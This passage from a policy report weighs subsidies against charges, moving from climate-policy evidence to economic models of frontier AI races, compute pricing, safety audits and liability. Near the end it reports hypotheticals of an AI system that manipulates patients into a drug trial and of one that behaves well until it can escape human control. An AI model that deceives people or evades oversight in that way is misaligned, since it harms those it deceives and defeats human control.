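Individual schemes can't show how payments and charges perform in general. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They first searched for sudden, large falls in emissions from a country's buildings, electricity, industry or transport, then checked which policies had changed around the same time. To identify the falls, they compared each country's emissions with those of other countries, allowing for economic growth, population and weather. They found 69 falls, averaging 19.4%, and in 63 cases a government had introduced or tightened at least one policy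 within two years.

Taxation was the only instrument whose effect alone was, in every sector, similar to or larger than its effect in combination with other policies. The study counts carbon taxes, fuel taxes and emissions trading as taxation. Subsidies usually either had a smaller effect alone or appeared among the successes only in combination. In developed economies, a third of the successes in transport combined subsidies with higher prices for pollution, and a fifth used higher prices alone. In industry, 43% of those economies' successes used higher prices alone.

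The published results are less clear-cut than a press summary from INET Oxford, an economics institute involved in the research, which concluded that "subsidies or regulations alone are insufficient". In the electricity sector of developing economies, subsidies alone accounted for two-thirds of the successes, and the researchers found no successful use of pricing. But that sector had very few successes, so the fraction means little by itself.

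Clean-energy credits in the United States also appear among the successes. Stechemesser and colleagues linked a large fall in US transport emissions to tax incentives and subsidies for low-emission vehicles, combined with efficiency standards for cars. They could not separate the effects of policies that operated at the same time, so they could not tell how much of the fall came from the credits. The standards may have caused most of it, or the credits may have made the standards easier to meet.

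The study is limited as a comparison of payments with charges because it reports which policies accompanied successes, not how often each kind of policy succeeded when governments tried it. If governments rarely use subsidies alone, few successes will involve subsidies alone, even if they work well. The study also looked only for falls in emissions, so it could not have detected payments that raised them, such as the French rebates.

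Other researchers objected that the study missed slow changes. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London said it overlooked the combined effect of thousands of smaller measures. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics gave the example of Britain's 2008 Climate Change Act, which set long-term limits on emissions but caused no sudden drop. This criticism applies especially to subsidies, which often work by gradually making a clean technology cheaper.

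Later work supports parts of the study but makes its ranking of instruments less certain. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) applied a new statistical method to earlier research on European transport by some of the same team. It detected many of the same falls in emissions, and the largest coincided with policies that made polluting more expensive, but the paper makes no strong claims about cause. *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) studied the gradual effect of 3,917 policies in 43 countries and estimated that they had lowered emissions in 2022 by 3.1 billion tons. Economic instruments had stronger effects than regulation or voluntary schemes, but that category includes both carbon taxes and subsidies for electric cars, so the result doesn't show whether taxes or subsidies work better.

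The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has reviewed research on this question twice. *The effects of climate policies on emissions* (2025) covered 187 studies and found that the median policy cut emissions by about 5% a year compared with no policy. The news site RegFollower reports that subsidies, carbon taxes and emissions trading all did well. *What makes climate change mitigation policies work?* (2026) combined 336 estimates from 121 studies and found that economic, regulatory and information policies were about equally effective.

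The evidence for charges has weaknesses too. Ankel-Peters argued in 2026 that most carbon prices have been so low that their effects are hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in emissions. The evidence that charges can work alone is still stronger than the evidence that subsidies can, but the research doesn't show that subsidies fail without a charge.

### What separated the failures from the successes

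The French and HFC-23 payments made the harmful product cheaper to buy or more profitable to make. A driver could collect €700 only by buying a new car, and a plant could earn credits only if it produced refrigerant. The Ugandan and American programs paid people to leave land alone, so they did not reward cutting trees or growing crops. If anything, retiring farmland made crops more expensive.

Recipients' control over the baseline mattered most for HFC-23, because a plant could increase its waste within months and earn more credits. A Ugandan forest owner could not grow a mature forest in two years to qualify for a larger payment, and satellites showed how many trees were standing. French buyers couldn't change their cars' official emissions either, although manufacturers could adjust a model to fall just below a threshold. The French scheme still raised total harm by increasing sales, so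 a baseline that recipients can't inflate doesn't ensure that a scheme reduces harm.

When other producers can replace the output that a payment removes, they usually cancel some or all of the payment's benefit without raising total harm above its earlier level. Farmers plow new land because crop prices have risen, and prices stay high only while total output is lower than before the payment. Total harm can rise only if the replacement output does more damage per unit than the output it replaces. In the earlier example where only the original ten firms were paid, newcomers replaced the entire cut because they could produce at the same cost. Good farmland is harder to add, which may explain why Wu estimated that only 20 acres in every 100 were replaced.

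The Ugandan trial was probably too small to test for this effect fully. Payments in sixty villages are unlikely to change national timber or farmland prices, but a national program might raise them, which would give people far from the protected forests a reason to cut down more trees.

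## How AI developers would respond to payments and charges

Baumol and Oates's result on entry applies to an industry of small, identical firms that anyone can join and in which harm rises with output. Frontier AI development doesn't fit this description well. A poorly designed payment could still raise total harm, but probably by speeding up a race among a few large developers rather than by attracting many small ones.

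### Whether a payment would attract new developers

Only a few companies develop frontier models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists six companies that signed a White House agreement on AI safety in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. All six are American, so the list leaves out Chinese developers. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a longer, worldwide list, but it includes specialists such as the image-generator developer Black Forest Labs.

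New laboratories can raise large sums before they have much to sell. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched in Paris in March 2026, raised €890 million in its first funding round, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*. Investors evidently back new developers without a safety subsidy, and a modest subsidy would add little to their incentive. Gan assumes that a developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, so even a payment that covered all of this would cut the developer's computing costs by only 5%. By contrast, the payment that more than doubled the number of firms in the earlier numerical example covered three-quarters of each firm's fixed cost.

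If a precaution slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would cost trillions of dollars, a payment equal to the harm it prevents could exceed everything else the developer earns. Companies would then have a strong reason to enter the industry, or at least to qualify as frontier developers.

The supply of chips and skilled staff would limit how quickly new developers could enter. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites research by Epoch AI showing that computing power accounts for most of AI companies' spending. Until chipmakers can expand production, a new laboratory can get chips only by outbidding other buyers. It also has to hire experienced researchers, many of whom already work for a rival. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. As with the scarce managers in the earlier example, some of the payment would go to chipmakers and researchers,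 and fewer developers would enter.

But the shortage of chips limits the industry's total scale more than the number of developers, because several laboratories can split the chips that one used before. Existing developers can also use a payment to grow or work faster, which may matter more than whether a sixth or seventh company enters the market.

Some of the harm may not depend on output either. Harm from bad advice grows with the number of customers, but if the danger is that someone builds a model capable of escaping human control, the tenth such model may add much less danger than the first. The danger then depends on how soon the first one arrives and how careful its developer is. Lawfare points out that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up often helps its rivals catch up. A payment that lets a careful developer move faster could therefore bring less careful ones to the same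 capability sooner, even if no new firms enter the industry.

### More developers, faster race

The number of developers in a race still matters even if their total supply of chips stays the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

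In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they expect to lose but race anyway, because a rival's catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when the number exceeds the critical level. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A payment meant to improve safety could reduce it if it attracted enough new firms to push the industry past the critical level.

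Gan reaches a similar conclusion but assumes that each developer has its own computing power, so a newcomer adds to the industry's total. Developers choose how much computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all of them, but arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. The table gives the results for the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field.

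| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three race, but each bears all the danger that it adds | 3% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three race, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.3% | 55 months | 12% |
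| Three follow the common rule that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three developers would put half their computing power into capability research. The results are therefore not forecasts, and the differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. Adding developers speeds up the race because each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. In another version, every newcomer adds as much danger as an existing developer. Individual developers may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

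The fourth row resembles a charge equal to the harm that each developer's research does to the others. The risk falls from 75% to 33%, but a developer can still gain by taking business from rivals. The model leaves out harm to the public, and a charge that included it would slow the race further. A payment for safety research alone would not reduce the reward for arriving early. Gan makes this point about the White House agreement, which requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

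A government might instead pay one developer to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the developer's commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, the response depends on the number of developers, *N*. Starting from an even race, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With two developers, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is worth less, rivals speed up, so paying just one developer for restraint becomes riskier as the number of developers grows.

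Having more developers is sometimes better, so a payment that encourages entry could be useful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. The advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, but they may also wait to learn from a rival's experiment. In that case, fewer firms enter than would maximize their joint profit.

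### Making computing power cheaper

The simplest payment is a discount on computing power that developers can use as they like. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's performance *p* and safety *s* are:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power a developer uses for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are *s* to 1.

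If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, an 80% chance. Computing power then becomes so cheap that the developer uses four times as much for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 85%. If θ is 1.5, it falls to 74%, because the more capable system is harder to make safe and the extra safety work doesn't fully offset that.

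Jensen and colleagues find that the same rule holds when identical developers choose how to divide their spending. Cheaper computing power makes them less safe if θ is larger than α/β, but not otherwise. A tax on computing power helps in the first case and a general subsidy helps in the second, so a government needs to know which case it is in. It would have little evidence for deciding, because researchers have studied how safety improves with computing power much less than how performance does.

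Subsidizing a single developer's computing power can increase the risk of disaster if the discount is small. With a large enough discount, the developer's rivals can barely compete, so it can put its cheap computing power into safety, and the risk approaches zero. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. A developer that kept gaining from better performance after its rivals had fallen behind would have less reason to invest in safety.

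Whether it is safer to subsidize the more cautious developer depends on how much less cautious its rival is. Jensen and colleagues measure caution by how difficult a developer believes safety to be. Subsidizing the more cautious developer makes it more likely to win, but also gives the rival a reason to cut corners to catch up. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, keeping it from winning matters more than the extra corner-cutting. If the rival is only slightly less cautious, it matters less who wins, and the corner-cutting can outweigh the benefit. In some such cases, subsidizing the *less* cautious developer is safer, because that developer can then focus less on performance, and the more cautious one won't compromise much on safety to keep up.

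Even the advice to help a much more cautious developer doesn't always hold. It holds if only the winner can cause a disaster, but it can fail if every developer can, because the loser's corner-cutting is then dangerous too. It can also fail if the developer is more cautious because it expects a disaster to do more harm, rather than because it expects safety to be more difficult.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a simplified race, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Jensen and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern, though companies may not behave like participants in a game.

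The results come from solving the model for many combinations of values, not from mathematical proof. The model also keeps the number of developers fixed, so it can't show whether a subsidy would attract new ones.

### Making safety cheaper

A subsidy restricted to safety research avoids paying for performance directly, but developers may use the improvement to take more risk. Robert Trager and colleagues studied this in a model of the tradeoff between safety and performance, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Suppose a developer is building a model with a 10% risk of disaster, and a research breakthrough halves the risk of any given design. The developer could build the same model at a 5% risk, or build a more capable one and still accept a 10% risk. If all of its rivals also choose the more capable model, no developer gains a lead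 and the risk is as high as it was before the breakthrough.

This is a form of risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer, like drivers who go faster because they wear seatbelts. Risk compensation usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Competition strengthens the effect, which can cancel the entire benefit in Trager and colleagues' model. Safety research can also raise total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to apply in practice.

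Cheaper safety still helps when developers can't easily improve performance any further. A reckless developer may already be building the most capable model it can, so it can't trade extra safety for more performance. A fairly cautious developer has held back some performance and can add it once safety becomes cheaper. Cheaper safety may therefore help most when developers care least about safety. Among cautious developers, a small reduction in the cost of safety may achieve nothing, and only a large one is sure to help.

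Gan's figures suggest that developers would offset part of any gain in safety by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept to the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tried, the faster race canceled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Developers respond similarly when each is required to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%. They put all the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers, but the risk still falls to 54%.

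Faster progress on safety doesn't necessarily end the race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while the safe level of capability gradually rises. When either firm gets ahead of that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger grows in proportion to the gap, racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium for both firms even when safety advances almost as fast as they do. But they could hold back more easily if they bore any of society's losses. This favors charges, which make risk more costly to the developer, over subsidies that only make safety cheaper.

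### Paying for results

Jensen concludes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the 2023 model, that changing the price of computing power doesn't look especially promising. Payments or taxes that depend on what developers do, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably be much better. In later work with Trager and Emery-Xu, which *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarizes, Jensen compares three such policies:

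- a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research
- a subsidy on all spending for developers whose plans meet a safety threshold
- a penalty for developers whose plans don't meet the threshold

All three generally promote safety better than an unrestricted subsidy. The two that use a threshold can be much more effective than the subsidy for safety research, in both safety and cost. A developer that receives cheaper safety research can still choose a riskier design, but it loses the certificate if its plans fall below the threshold. An auditor has to judge how safe the developer will be *after* it receives the subsidy, because choosing the developers that are safest beforehand would not prevent them or their excluded rivals from becoming less safe afterwards.

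The certified subsidy raises developers' profits, so it could attract new developers or help existing ones grow. The penalty doesn't, but developers might still accept it. If each developer would act safely as long as the others did, a penalty that stops rivals from acting unsafely can leave them all better off, and they may even prefer a severe penalty.

Paying developers to report dangerous capabilities can also lead their rivals to speed up. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability and can warn the people who defend against it. The warning helps them prepare, but a competitor can also take it as a sign that the laboratory is making progress. A subsidy for reporting leads to more warnings and makes each one more likely to prompt the competitor to speed up. In the model, the subsidy can reduce accident risk only if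 the laboratory itself would lose little from an accident, and even then it should have a limit.

### Rewards and penalties between rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and penalties directly. In its model, some developers always follow safety precautions and others never do. Safe developers pay for their precautions and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers avoid that cost and move at a higher speed, *s*. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, which is shared if there is a tie. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability *r*. The strategy that earns more spreads because other developers copy it.

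When the prize is large enough to ignore smaller costs, two comparisons determine the outcome. Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they win it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *r*. Safety is therefore better for the pair if:

*s*(1 − *r*) < 1

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the entire prize. Counting one meeting with each type of opponent, a safe developer earns ½ + 0 and an unsafe one earns (1 − *r*)(*s*/2 + *s*). Safety therefore spreads only if:

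3*s*(1 − *r*) < 1

With an unsafe speed of 1.5, the first condition holds when the risk of disaster is above 0.33 and the second when it is above 0.78, which creates three zones of risk.

| Risk of disaster | Better for developers jointly | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Policy is needed only in the middle zone, where each developer's interest conflicts with the common interest. Han and colleagues add safe developers that slow unsafe rivals as a penalty, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them. They also consider safe developers that reward other safe ones by speeding them up, such as by sharing knowledge or staff. Both actions also slow the developer that takes them.

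Penalties usually work better in the middle zone because they take away the speed that gives unsafe developers their advantage. A penalty that completely stops an unsafe developer makes safety spread throughout the zone, even if it also stops the developer imposing it. A reward leaves unsafe developers as fast as before, and it helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. For example, a reward that adds 1.5 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's lets rewarding developers prevail against unsafe ones when the risk is above 0.56. But rewarding developers then lose out to safe ones that accept rewards and give none. Rewards work better than penalties only when the giver loses a lot of speed and the recipient gains much more.

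When the risk is below 0.33, cheap and powerful penalties can cause over-regulation, in which developers act safely even though moving fast would have been better for all of them. Rewards don't have this effect, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when it is clearly dangerous.

This recommendation doesn't carry over easily to governments. Jensen and colleagues describe their work as a study of government taxes and subsidies, but its rewards and penalties come from rival developers. Rewards do no damage in the low-risk zone because the developers that give them lose out and disappear. A government wouldn't disappear, so it could keep paying developers to take precautions that weren't worth taking.

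The model also omits harm to the public. *To regulate or not* (2019) explains that in the underlying model, the risk falls on the unsafe developer itself. If a disaster harmed the public as much as it harmed the developers, safety would become the better choice at a risk of about 0.17 instead of 0.33. The zone in which penalties can over-regulate would shrink by half, and it would shrink further if the disaster harmed the public more than the developers.

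### Developers and the companies that build on their models

Many companies adapt a frontier model for their own products, so a government must also decide whether payments and charges should apply to the model's provider or to those companies. In Tsoy's model, fines and subsidies both raise safety spending but have opposite effects on profits, and a subsidy can fail if it goes to the wrong company. The companies that use a model decide how much safety training their products need and add whatever the provider doesn't supply. Suppose they want 100 units, of which the provider supplies 40 and they add 60. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 70, they cut their own contribution to 30, and the products are no safer. A subsidy to the companies would raise the total they want. Subsidizing the provider works when the provider already supplies so much that the companies add nothing.

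Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Companies that build on a model probably do little work of their own to reduce these risks, so paying the developer would displace less of that work.

Charges can also lead one company to put less effort into safety because another must put in more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. They show that a weak safety standard for the specialist alone, enforced by strict penalties, can make the final product less safe.

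A safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe, as a simple case with fixed revenue shares shows. Suppose each unit of safety in the product earns $4, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and adding units costs each company the square of the number it adds, in dollars. Each company profits most by adding one unit, so the product has two. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to have at least 1.6 units. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must add all 1.6 to stay in business. The developer saves $1 and loses only $0.80 in revenue, so it stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 2 units to 1.6. Requiring the developer to add at least one unit as well would prevent this.

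The fixed threshold causes this problem, so a payment with a threshold can cause it too. If the government paid the specialist $0.50 for any product with at least 1.6 units, the developer would again add nothing, and the government would have paid for a fall in safety. A payment of $1 for every unit would work better, because the specialist would add 1.5 units and the developer would still add one, for a total of 2.5. A charge of $1 for each unit by which the product fell short of a high benchmark would have the same effect. The thresholds that Jensen favors for developers could therefore backfire if a government applied them only to the companies that adapt the models.

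Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy does not find that weak standards backfire, and attributes the difference partly to the simpler costs and the lack of competition between specialists in Laufer and colleagues' model. In both models, strict rules can drive a company out of the market, and in Tsoy's model that company may be the only provider.

### What the models leave out

As of early December 2026, no published model appears to combine a safety subsidy with free entry of AI developers, which is what Baumol and Oates's result is about. Gan compares races with different numbers of developers, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but neither lets a subsidy determine the number. Models of charges on frontier developers are also scarce. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that helps laboratories pool computing power and data, and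 charges them a fee equal to the extra risk of catastrophe from the resulting faster progress. The fee applies to the risk added by pooling, but not to the risk that a laboratory creates alone.

Most of the models also assume that someone can observe how safe a developer is, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Many assume that the same policy applies to all developers, but a national scheme would leave out foreign ones. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete each other.

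Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how many new developers it would take to cancel the benefit of a safety payment. Suppose a payment leads three developers to raise their safety spending from 5% to 25% of their computing power, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54% even after they speed up. If every newcomer matched their pace and added as much danger as each of them, the probability would be 64% with four developers, 72% with five and 78% with six. The number of developers would therefore have to double before the payment did more harm than good. A modest payment seems unlikely to attract that many while chips and experienced researchers are scarce. If developers could spend the payment on performance, however, it might increase the risk even without new entrants.

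## Designing a charge on AI risk

A charge on AI risk is hard to design mainly because nobody can directly observe the expected harm it should match, so a government has to charge for something it can measure. It also has to decide whether to collect the money before or after any harm occurs, and anticipate how developers will try to avoid paying.

### What to charge for

In their July 2026 survey of AI taxes, Faivre and Cen write that a tax meant to change behavior should apply to an amount that a tax office can verify from records, that is close to the harmful activity, and that the developer can still reduce. Few proposals meet all of these conditions for safety, partly because most had other aims. The economists Korinek and Lockwood considered taxes on computing power and on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, as ways to raise revenue when income shifts from workers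 to owners of capital. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use. By contrast, Sammet and Wale designed a tax on training data and model size to slow progress toward AGI.

| Charge on | How closely it tracks risk | How to avoid it | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | Weakly, because it misses training | Build a model in-house instead of buying access | Korinek and Lockwood |
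| Computing power | Partly, because it covers training but ignores care | Own the data center, if the tax covers only rentals | Korinek and Lockwood |
| Electricity | Weakly, because it includes computing unrelated to AI | Move the data center | Virginia's legislature |
| Unusually high profits | Weakly, because safe and unsafe profits count alike | Report the profits in another country | Faivre and Cen, for the risks of large models |
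| Training data and model size | Partly, while larger models are more dangerous | Combine several small models | Sammet and Wale |
| Assessed risk | Closely, if the assessment is accurate | Prepare for the test without reducing the risk | Faivre and Cen, as a tax discount |
| Harm that has occurred | Directly, if someone can trace it | Hide the incident or go bankrupt | Existing liability law, in part |

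Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but a tax on it rewards developers for using less of it, not for taking more care. If two developers each use $1 billion of computing power, a 10% tax charges each of them $100 million, even if one causes $20 million of expected harm and the other causes $200 million. The careless developer can't lower its bill by becoming more careful. The tax also applies to computing power used for safety research. It may still reduce risk by slowing developers down, but it would have to cover the data centers that large developers own. Faivre and Cen point out that this requires a fixed amount per unit of computing power, because a company that uses its own computers pays no price on which to base a percentage.

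A tax on profits is less closely tied to risk. It can take money from the companies that gain most from large models, but Faivre and Cen acknowledge that it doesn't put a price on any particular harm. A developer that lost money while building a dangerous system would pay nothing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies' stock, which would raise money for a public fund but couldn't reward a company for taking more care later.

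Sammet and Wale's tax multiplies a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the amount of training data and a tax rate. In their example, they set the rate so that the developer of a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training data would owe $1 billion. The developer of a small model that detects skin cancer would owe very little. Because the tax is proportional to the amount of data, a developer would gain nothing by splitting its data into ten batches and training on one at a time.

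The simple formula also limits the damage if the government misjudges how large a dangerous model has to be. If the tax on such a model were $1 trillion and a breakthrough halved the number of parameters it needed, the tax would still be $500 billion, which nobody could afford. With the same breakthrough, a tax that rose steeply above some size might fall by a factor of a million. But no formula based on size can keep up with every change in model design. Friedman (2025) warns in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that new designs could make smaller models dangerous, which a fixed size threshold would miss.

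One reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal objected that the first developer to reach a capability adds much more risk than those who follow, which the proposal ignores. Suppose the first adds $1 billion of expected harm and each of four followers adds $100 million. A uniform tax equal to the average, $280 million, would undercharge the leader by $720 million and overcharge each follower by $180 million. The reader suggested charging only models close to the largest in existence, and charging them more the further they are above the threshold.

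That would make it more expensive to be first, which is useful in a race. But followers are not always less dangerous. A criminal looking for help with a cyberattack needs only one developer with weak safeguards, so a careless fifth developer could add more risk than the four careful ones before it.

A charge on assessed risk could account for both a developer's care and its position in the race. Faivre and Cen suggest a simple version in which developers pay less tax if their systems do well on public tests of safety. They warn that the government would have to keep updating the tests, because companies could learn to pass them without much reducing the underlying risk. Assessed risk is therefore the best basis for a charge in principle, but also the one that depends most on the quality of the measurement.

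### Charging before or after the harm

A government can charge a developer before any harm occurs, through a tax, a required insurance premium or a deposit that the developer loses if it breaks the rules. It can also charge afterwards, through liability or fines. The government needs to know less if it charges afterwards, because a court measures damage that has already happened and the developer, which usually knows its own systems best, decides which precautions are worth taking.

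In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Current US law mostly relies on negligence, so victims have to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented their injury. Weil objects that nobody yet knows which precautions would make advanced AI safe. A developer could therefore cause a disaster and owe nothing because it had followed standard practice.

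Strict liability still fails if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it owes more in damages than it can pay. Friedman notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that no AI company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so that is the correct charge. The table shows how much of this expected harm a developer with $50 billion in assets would take into account. The optimistic developer believes the chance is only 1 in 100,000.

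| Charge | Most the developer can lose | Cost expected at a 1 in 1,000 chance | Cost expected by the optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charge before harm | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Liability, if it could pay in full | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Liability limited by its assets | $50 billion | $50 million | $0.5 million |

Limited assets cut the incentive to a twentieth of what it should be, and optimism cuts it by a further factor of 100. If a $20 million safeguard halved the chance of catastrophe, it would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million. A developer that agreed with the government about the risk would buy the safeguard because it would expect to save $25 million in damages, but an optimistic developer would expect to save only $250,000 and would not buy it.

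Liability gives developers even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would be worth $900 million to the public but nothing to either developer, because $100 billion in damages would still bankrupt them.

Charging beforehand avoids both problems, since the developer can afford $1 billion and owes it regardless of what it believes about the risk. But the charge must fall when the developer takes precautions, or the developer will have no reason to take them. The government also has to estimate the risk correctly. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, it would charge only $100 million. A developer expecting a $300 million profit would then go ahead, even though it would impose $1 billion of expected harm on others.

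### When a regulator can't see what developers believe

Guerreiro and colleagues' finding that hidden disagreement about risk undermines Pigouvian taxes applies even to charges imposed before any harm occurs. In their model, a developer can release a product to everyone immediately or try it on a limited number of users first. A trial provides information about the product's harm but also causes some of it. After the trial, the developer either releases the product widely or withdraws it.

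A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs leads the developer to make the right decisions if everyone agrees about the risk. But an optimistic developer will release the product too readily.

A tax based on the regulator's estimate of the harm corrects most of this error, but not all of it. An optimistic developer still underestimates the harm it will suffer itself. It also overestimates the chance that a trial will lead to a profitable release, so it includes too many people in the trial. The regulator could correct for this by taxing optimistic developers more, but it doesn't know which ones they are. If it asked them, they would exaggerate their worries to pay less tax.

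The regulator could instead set one tax rate for everyone, but trials would then be the right size only on average. More optimistic developers would still run larger trials than less optimistic ones. The decision is simpler once a trial has produced results, because the regulator can charge nothing if the product is worth releasing and tax all of its revenue if it isn't.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose two stages of approval. First, the regulator either allows a full release or limits the developer to a trial with a maximum number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe. In the model, every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator and wants a trial at least as large as the limit, so they all run trials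 of exactly that size.

This result applies only to taxes with a constant rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax with a sudden jump could work as well as approval if it took all the revenue of a developer that chose the wrong trial size. A large enough subsidy for choosing the right size would also work. Gans (2025) found that a tax charged before harm occurs could reach the best outcome, but his model had no hidden disagreement about risk. These findings favor setting the trial size directly, then using a charge to enforce the limit if that is convenient.

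Approval also works better than a tax when developers can't pay for the harm. In a version of the model where everyone agrees about the risk but no tax can exceed the developer's revenue, a tax charged after harm fails for both the trial and the final release. A tax charged before harm works only for the final release, while the two-stage policy works for both.

But the approach depends on the regulator's good judgment, because the model assumes that society should act on the regulator's beliefs. It also requires a trial that can't cause a catastrophe. If a release can't be reversed, the two stages reduce to a single decision to allow or forbid it. Guerreiro and colleagues give Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos to a limited set of users as an example of a trial. Limiting users does less to prevent an accident inside a developer's own laboratory.

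### Charging for disasters no developer could pay for

To address the judgment-proof problem, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. In Weil's example, an AI system runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. The injured patients could sue, and the damages would reflect both their injuries and the danger of building a system that will deceive and coerce people.

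This works better when near misses are more common. Suppose the developer again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the developer should expect to cause about one near miss, and $1 billion in damages for it would create the right incentive. If there are only ten for every catastrophe, the developer has about a 1% chance of causing a near miss, and the damages would have to be $100 billion. The developer could pay only $50 billion, so its incentive would be $500 million, which is half the right amount but ten times what it would be if the developer paid only for an actual catastrophe. For a $10 trillion catastrophe with the same ratio of near misses, the incentive would be only 5% of the right amount.

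The most dangerous systems may give no warning. Weil concedes that a system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. To set damages for a near miss, a court would have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, and large damages would give developers a strong reason to conceal near misses. If warnings turned out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval of models, as for new drugs.

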